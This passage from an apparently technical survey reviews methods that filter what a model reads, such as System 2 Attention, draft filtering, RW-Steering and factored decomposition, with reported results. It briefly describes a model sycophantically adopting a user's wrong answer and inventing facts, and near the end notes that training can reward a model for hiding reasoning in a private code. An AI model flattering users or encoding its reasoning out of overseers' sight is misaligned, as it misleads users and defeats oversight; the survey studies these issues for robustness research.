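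Objects also occupy connected regions, which the training can exploit. With one part, iFAM scored 86.9% on MetaShift with the shaping terms and 79.1% without them, not much better than the fine-tuned full-image model's 76.8%. No comparable rule picks out the right words in a beer review. Remarks about smell and appearance look much alike and may be in the same sentence, and a selector can't learn from pretraining which of the two the label is about.

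### When the cue lies on the object

Chest X-rays are a harder case for iFAM. In one dataset for detecting a collapsed lung, many of the positive images show a tube that doctors inserted to treat the condition. Aniraj and colleagues measured performance on images without tubes using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. A fine-tuned full-image model scored 54.3%, iFAM scored 65.9%, and a model also trained on human-drawn outlines of the disease scored 82.0%. Removing a part that covered the central chest, where tubes often appear, raised iFAM's AUC on images without tubes by 1.4 points but lowered its AUC on the whole test set by 1.5 points.

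Rammohan and colleagues found a case where restricting a classifier to selected regions made it less robust. The classifier had to identify whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, and it could use gender as a cue because few of the blond people in the dataset are men. A full-image model correctly classified 31.1% of blond men. Accuracy on this group fell to 23.3% with crops chosen by pretrained attention, because the crops showed the face or lower body instead of the hair. Adding a small network that learned from the task to shift attention to the hair raised it to 66.1%, with an overall accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 94.2% for the full-image model.

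The hair and the face are in different parts of the image, so a selection of patches could in principle show the predictor one without the other. But if every waterbird in the training images were white and every landbird brown, any patches that showed the bird would also show its colour.

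## Filtering what a language model reads before it answers

The systems described so far train a predictor, and usually a selector, for one task. A large language model can do both jobs without further training. In a first pass, it follows an instruction in the prompt to extract or rewrite the relevant part of its input. It then answers from the result alone in a second pass.

A prompted filter gets no feedback from the answering step, so the filter and the answering step can't learn through training to exchange hidden signals. But the filter also hasn't been trained for the task, so how well it works depends on the model's general ability and the wording of the instruction.

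### System 2 Attention

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested an early version of this with LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The name refers to a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The method has two steps:

1. The model receives the user's text and an instruction to extract the part that is unbiased and not the user's opinion. It also has to state the user's question separately.
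2. The model receives only this extract and the question, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way.

One test added user remarks to trivia questions. For the question of which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar, the remark was "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model agreed and made up a career in the band for Depp. After the first step removed the remark, the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves. Other remarks suggested the right answer or cast doubt on it. The table shows accuracy over all the remarks, as judged by GPT-4.

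| What the model answered from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question without a remark | 82.0% |
| Question with a remark | 62.8% |
| Question with a remark, plus an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| Extract and original text | 74.5% |
| Extract only | 80.3% |

The remarks lowered the model's score by 19 points, and answering from the extract alone recovered more than 17 of them. The instruction alone recovered about half as many. With it, the model still scored only 38% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

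The last two rows show that accuracy fell by almost six points when the model saw the original text alongside the extract, even though the prompt described the original as possibly biased. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that a model has to stop attending to misleading text altogether. The test had only 200 prompts, so chance could explain part of the gap, but the result fits the argument for hiding text instead of just marking it.

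Hiding remarks can also remove helpful information. When the user suggested the right answer, the ordinary model did better than it did with no remark, but System 2 Attention lost this advantage.

A second test added an irrelevant sentence to mathematical word problems. In a problem about how much candy Mary has, the added sentence was "Max has 1000 more books than Mary." Filtering raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and by about 12 points when it was random. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

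### Rewriting instead of cutting

A selector that cuts words out can pass on only words from the original text, but a language model that rewrites the text can add new ones. The candy problem, for example, ends with the question "how many does Mary have in total?", which the first pass rewrote as "How many pieces of candy does Mary have in total?" Adding "pieces of candy" was correct, but it meant that the filter had done part of the work of solving the problem.

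Excluded content can get through in the same way. In a hypothetical case, the first pass might delete the user's remark about Johnny Depp but rewrite the question as "Is Johnny Depp the actor who performs with Dogstar?" The answering step would still receive the user's suggestion, so the filter would guarantee only that the original wording is excluded.

Rewriting can also change the text the user asked about. In a third test, users asked for comments on an argument and said whether they liked it. GPT-4 rated the comments' neutrality on a scale where 5 is neutral. The comments scored 2.23 with the user's opinion included, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest the rewriting also toned down slanted language in the argument itself. That makes the comments more neutral, but they may no longer address what the argument said.

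A developer can restore the guarantee by having the model list the numbers of the sentences to keep and having software copy those sentences. Weston and Sukhbaatar mention a similar idea, generating only the parts to leave out, as a way to save computation. But the model would still read everything before choosing the sentences, so a misleading remark could influence its choice.

### A filter can be misled by what it reads

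Many systems show a language model its earlier attempt at a problem and ask for a better one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that a wrong draft makes similar errors more likely in the new solution, even when the prompt tells the model to check the draft first.

Warning the model that a draft was wrong did not reliably help. On 21 difficult problems from the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition, Nemotron-32B lost 15 points when it received a wrong draft, but only 3 when the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect. GPT-OSS-120B lost 12.5 points without the label and 21 with it.

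They then tried two ways of cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised version in view. The second is a filter:

1. The model reads only the problem and writes a general plan for solving it, without any calculations.
2. It reads the draft and keeps the steps that are correct and fit the plan, with a short explanation of each.
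3. It solves the problem with only the filtered draft in view.

The table gives the average accuracy of six open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, calculated from the published scores. The prompt for the second column leaves out the instruction to check the draft, to match the prompts for the last two columns.

| | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
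| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 59.2 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 57.5 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 54.8 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 54.4 |
| Code reasoning (CRUXEval-I) | 69.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 60.9 |

Filtering removed nearly all the harm on the science questions, most of the harm on mathematics and about half on code. Revision did slightly better on mathematics and code but recovered less than a third of the loss on the science questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute revision's failures to the drag itself, because a model has to read a wrong draft to revise it and may accept the draft's main mistake. The filter is partly protected because it writes its plan before it reads the draft. A developer could use the same order in other systems by having the model list the information it needs before showing it the documents.

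The averages combine very different results from individual models. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.8 with a filtered draft and 58.6 with no draft, while Nemotron-32B scored 92.0 with a filtered draft and 80.4 with no draft. Nemotron's filter may have kept useful steps from the draft, but planning also gave the model extra computation that it didn't get in the run without a draft. Scores could also change sharply with the number of wrong drafts. Qwen3-32B scored 58.4 on the science questions after filtering one wrong draft, but 31.7 after filtering two.

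A filter was less necessary for stronger models. On the same mathematics problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1% to 84.8% and left Gemini 3 Pro's unchanged at 99.4%. Cheng and colleagues tested the filter only on the open models.

Smaller selectors have the same problem. The hotel selector, for example, picked out "filthy" from a sentence about a car. A language model understands much more of the sentence, but it still has to read misleading text to reject it.

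### Filtering compared with training a model to resist

Another approach is to leave the misleading text in place and train the model not to use it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this with filtering in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*. They gave models a question along with a mixture of relevant passages and inappropriate ones, such as fake news, hate speech, private data and false statements. In the filtering method, the model judged each passage, and software deleted the ones it rejected.

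Their alternative, RW-Steering, fine-tunes the model to write down which passages are inappropriate and then answer, all in one response. The training also includes examples with only a few inappropriate passages, so that the model learns to cope with the occasional one it misses. The model still sees every passage when it answers, so there is no guarantee that the inappropriate ones won't affect the answer.

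The table shows results for Qwen2, a small model. The score averages GPT-4o's ratings of how well an answer matched a reference answer and how free it was of inappropriate content.

| Share of inappropriate passages | No filter | Filter | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 59.3 | 58.4 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

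The filter worked nearly as well as training when 5% of the passages were inappropriate, but at 25% it was no better than having no filter.

One possible reason is that a filter that misses a single inappropriate passage prevents little of the damage. In the first column, the score fell by 12 points when the share of inappropriate passages rose from zero to 5%, and by only another 14 when it rose from 5% to 95%. If a filter catches each inappropriate passage with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it removes all of them 90% of the time when there is one, 35% when there are ten and 14% when there are nineteen.

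Qwen2's filter was probably much worse than that. In a separate test with fake news, filtering raised the rating for freedom from inappropriate content only from 51.2 to 53.1, while RW-Steering reached 82.0. A model this small may be unable to recognise fake news from a prompt.

The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of hiding passages from the effect of training, because only the model that kept all the text had special training. Testing a filter trained on the same labels would show whether hiding the passages adds anything. The automatic ratings may also exaggerate the difference. For another small model, Gemma-2-2b, human raters checked 100 samples. On the average of the two ratings, RW-Steering beat the filter by 16 points with GPT-4o as the rater, but by only about 5 with human raters.

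Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples in which the model checked a draft, then reused it if it was correct or started again if not. On difficult problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% reached without a draft. On the 2025 problems, it rose by only two points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, much as System 2 Attention lost the benefit of correct suggestions.

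### When a filter removes too much

The tests above all include text that the model would do better without. In the master's thesis *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) filtered passages that were all relevant, so the tests in the thesis show what is lost through selection when there is nothing misleading to remove. The model answers a question, comments on its own answer and then makes a final decision, and it is given the passages at each step.

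The filter used importance scores, as FRESH does. It scored each token by its influence on the output of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and kept every sentence that contained a token in the top 5%. The questions came from HotpotQA and had two answer options each. Comparison questions ask about two separate things, such as which of two magazines started first. Bridge questions require connecting facts from two passages. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

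| | Comparison: all text | Comparison: filtered | Bridge: all text | Bridge: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 67.0 | 87.9 | 96.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.5 | 83.0 | 90.2 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 | 78.5 | 91.9 | 93.8 |

The losses on comparison questions occurred because the filter removed information needed for the comparison. For example, when a question asked which of two mines was more valuable, the filter dropped the only sentence about one of them, and the model replied that it could not tell.

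The gains on bridge questions are harder to trust. Phi-3-mini's first answers were right only 9.7% of the time with filtered text, compared with 52.1% with all the text. Missing information should push accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, not far below it, so something else must have led the model to the wrong option. The worked example in the prompt shows a wrong first answer followed by a comment rejecting it. A model that copied this pattern and always switched to the other option would score 90.3% on the filtered bridge questions, even if it ignored the text when revising. The improvement may come more from this switching than from better evidence.

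One bridge question asked for the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife. The filter removed the link between Miller and his stage name, Ewan MacColl, but kept the information that Peggy Seeger was an American folk singer. Phi-3-mini correctly answered "American", but wrongly stated that the context identified Seeger as Miller's wife. The filtered text was not sufficient to support the answer, which the model had apparently guessed because the passage was about Seeger.

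Candussio also compared filtering with summarising on 92 questions from WikiHop, which often require facts from several documents. Summaries gave the worst results for all three models. However, the models were prompted for a meaningful summary in under 500 words without being shown the question, so they could easily leave out a detail needed to answer it. The result is therefore weak evidence against summaries written with the question in mind.

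### Answering from the reasoning alone

A language model can also answer from its own reasoning alone. It first writes out this reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, and then answers without seeing the question again. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model can still see the question when it answers, so a cue in the question can affect the answer directly, even if the cue doesn't appear in the reasoning.

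Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a partial version of this, called *factored decomposition*. They prompted a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, without training it for the purpose:

1. The model reads the question and breaks it into simpler sub-questions.
2. It answers each sub-question in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question.
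3. It uses these answers to fill in or change the remaining sub-questions, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It receives the original question again, together with the sub-questions and their answers, and gives its final answer.

One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. If a user adds "I think it's yes", the remark should not affect the answer to a separate question about how many members Guster had.

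The table covers 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice question sets. The second column shows how accuracy changed when the prompt contained a biasing cue, such as an answer suggested by the user. The last column shows how often the final answer changed after the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning.

| | Accuracy | Change with a biasing cue | Answers changed by a mistake |
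|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7 | −10.5 | – |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | −11.3 | 9.6 |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6 | −16.0 | 28.7 |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8 | −3.6 | 33.6 |

Neither writing out the reasoning nor breaking up the question within one context reduced the effect of the cue. The effect became small only when the model answered the sub-questions without seeing the cue. This is good evidence that the reduction came from hiding the cue, not from the format of the reasoning. The remaining loss of 3.6 points could come from sub-questions that repeat the cue or from the last step, where the model sees the cue again.

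This protection came with a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on ordinary questions. If the figures in the first two columns can be combined, factored decomposition would make fewer mistakes than chain of thought only when more than about 55% of prompts contained such a cue. The final answer also depended more on the reasoning, which makes the reasoning a better explanation but also makes a mistake in one sub-answer more likely to produce a wrong final answer.

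*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) goes further and removes the question from the answering step. It also uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write a chain of thought of limited length and then answer from that chain alone. Training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.1% to 79.9% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. On average, accuracy was within 3 to 4 points of that of a similarly trained model that could still see the question.

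That loss is much smaller than the roughly 16 points that Wiegreffe and colleagues' T5 pipeline lost on everyday questions. The tasks and models differ, but the training also differs. T5's explanation writer was not rewarded for leading the predictor to the right answer, while the Markovian model learned to write reasoning that its own answering step could use.

Such training can also reward the model for writing in a private code, as can training a selector and predictor together. The paper argues that this is unlikely in practice, partly because the training penalises the model for departing from the kind of text it wrote before. It also reports that corrupting the chain of thought lowered the probability of the answer more than it did in models that could still see the question. This shows that the model relied on the chain, but corrupting a coded message would have the same effect. Holvoet's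 check, which gives the text to a model that had no part in the training, is better suited to telling a code from ordinary text.

Neither the accuracy nor the corruption results show whether the trained model resists a misleading cue. The step that writes the chain still reads the whole question, including any answer the user suggests. If that step produces an argument for the suggested answer, the final step must answer from that argument alone.
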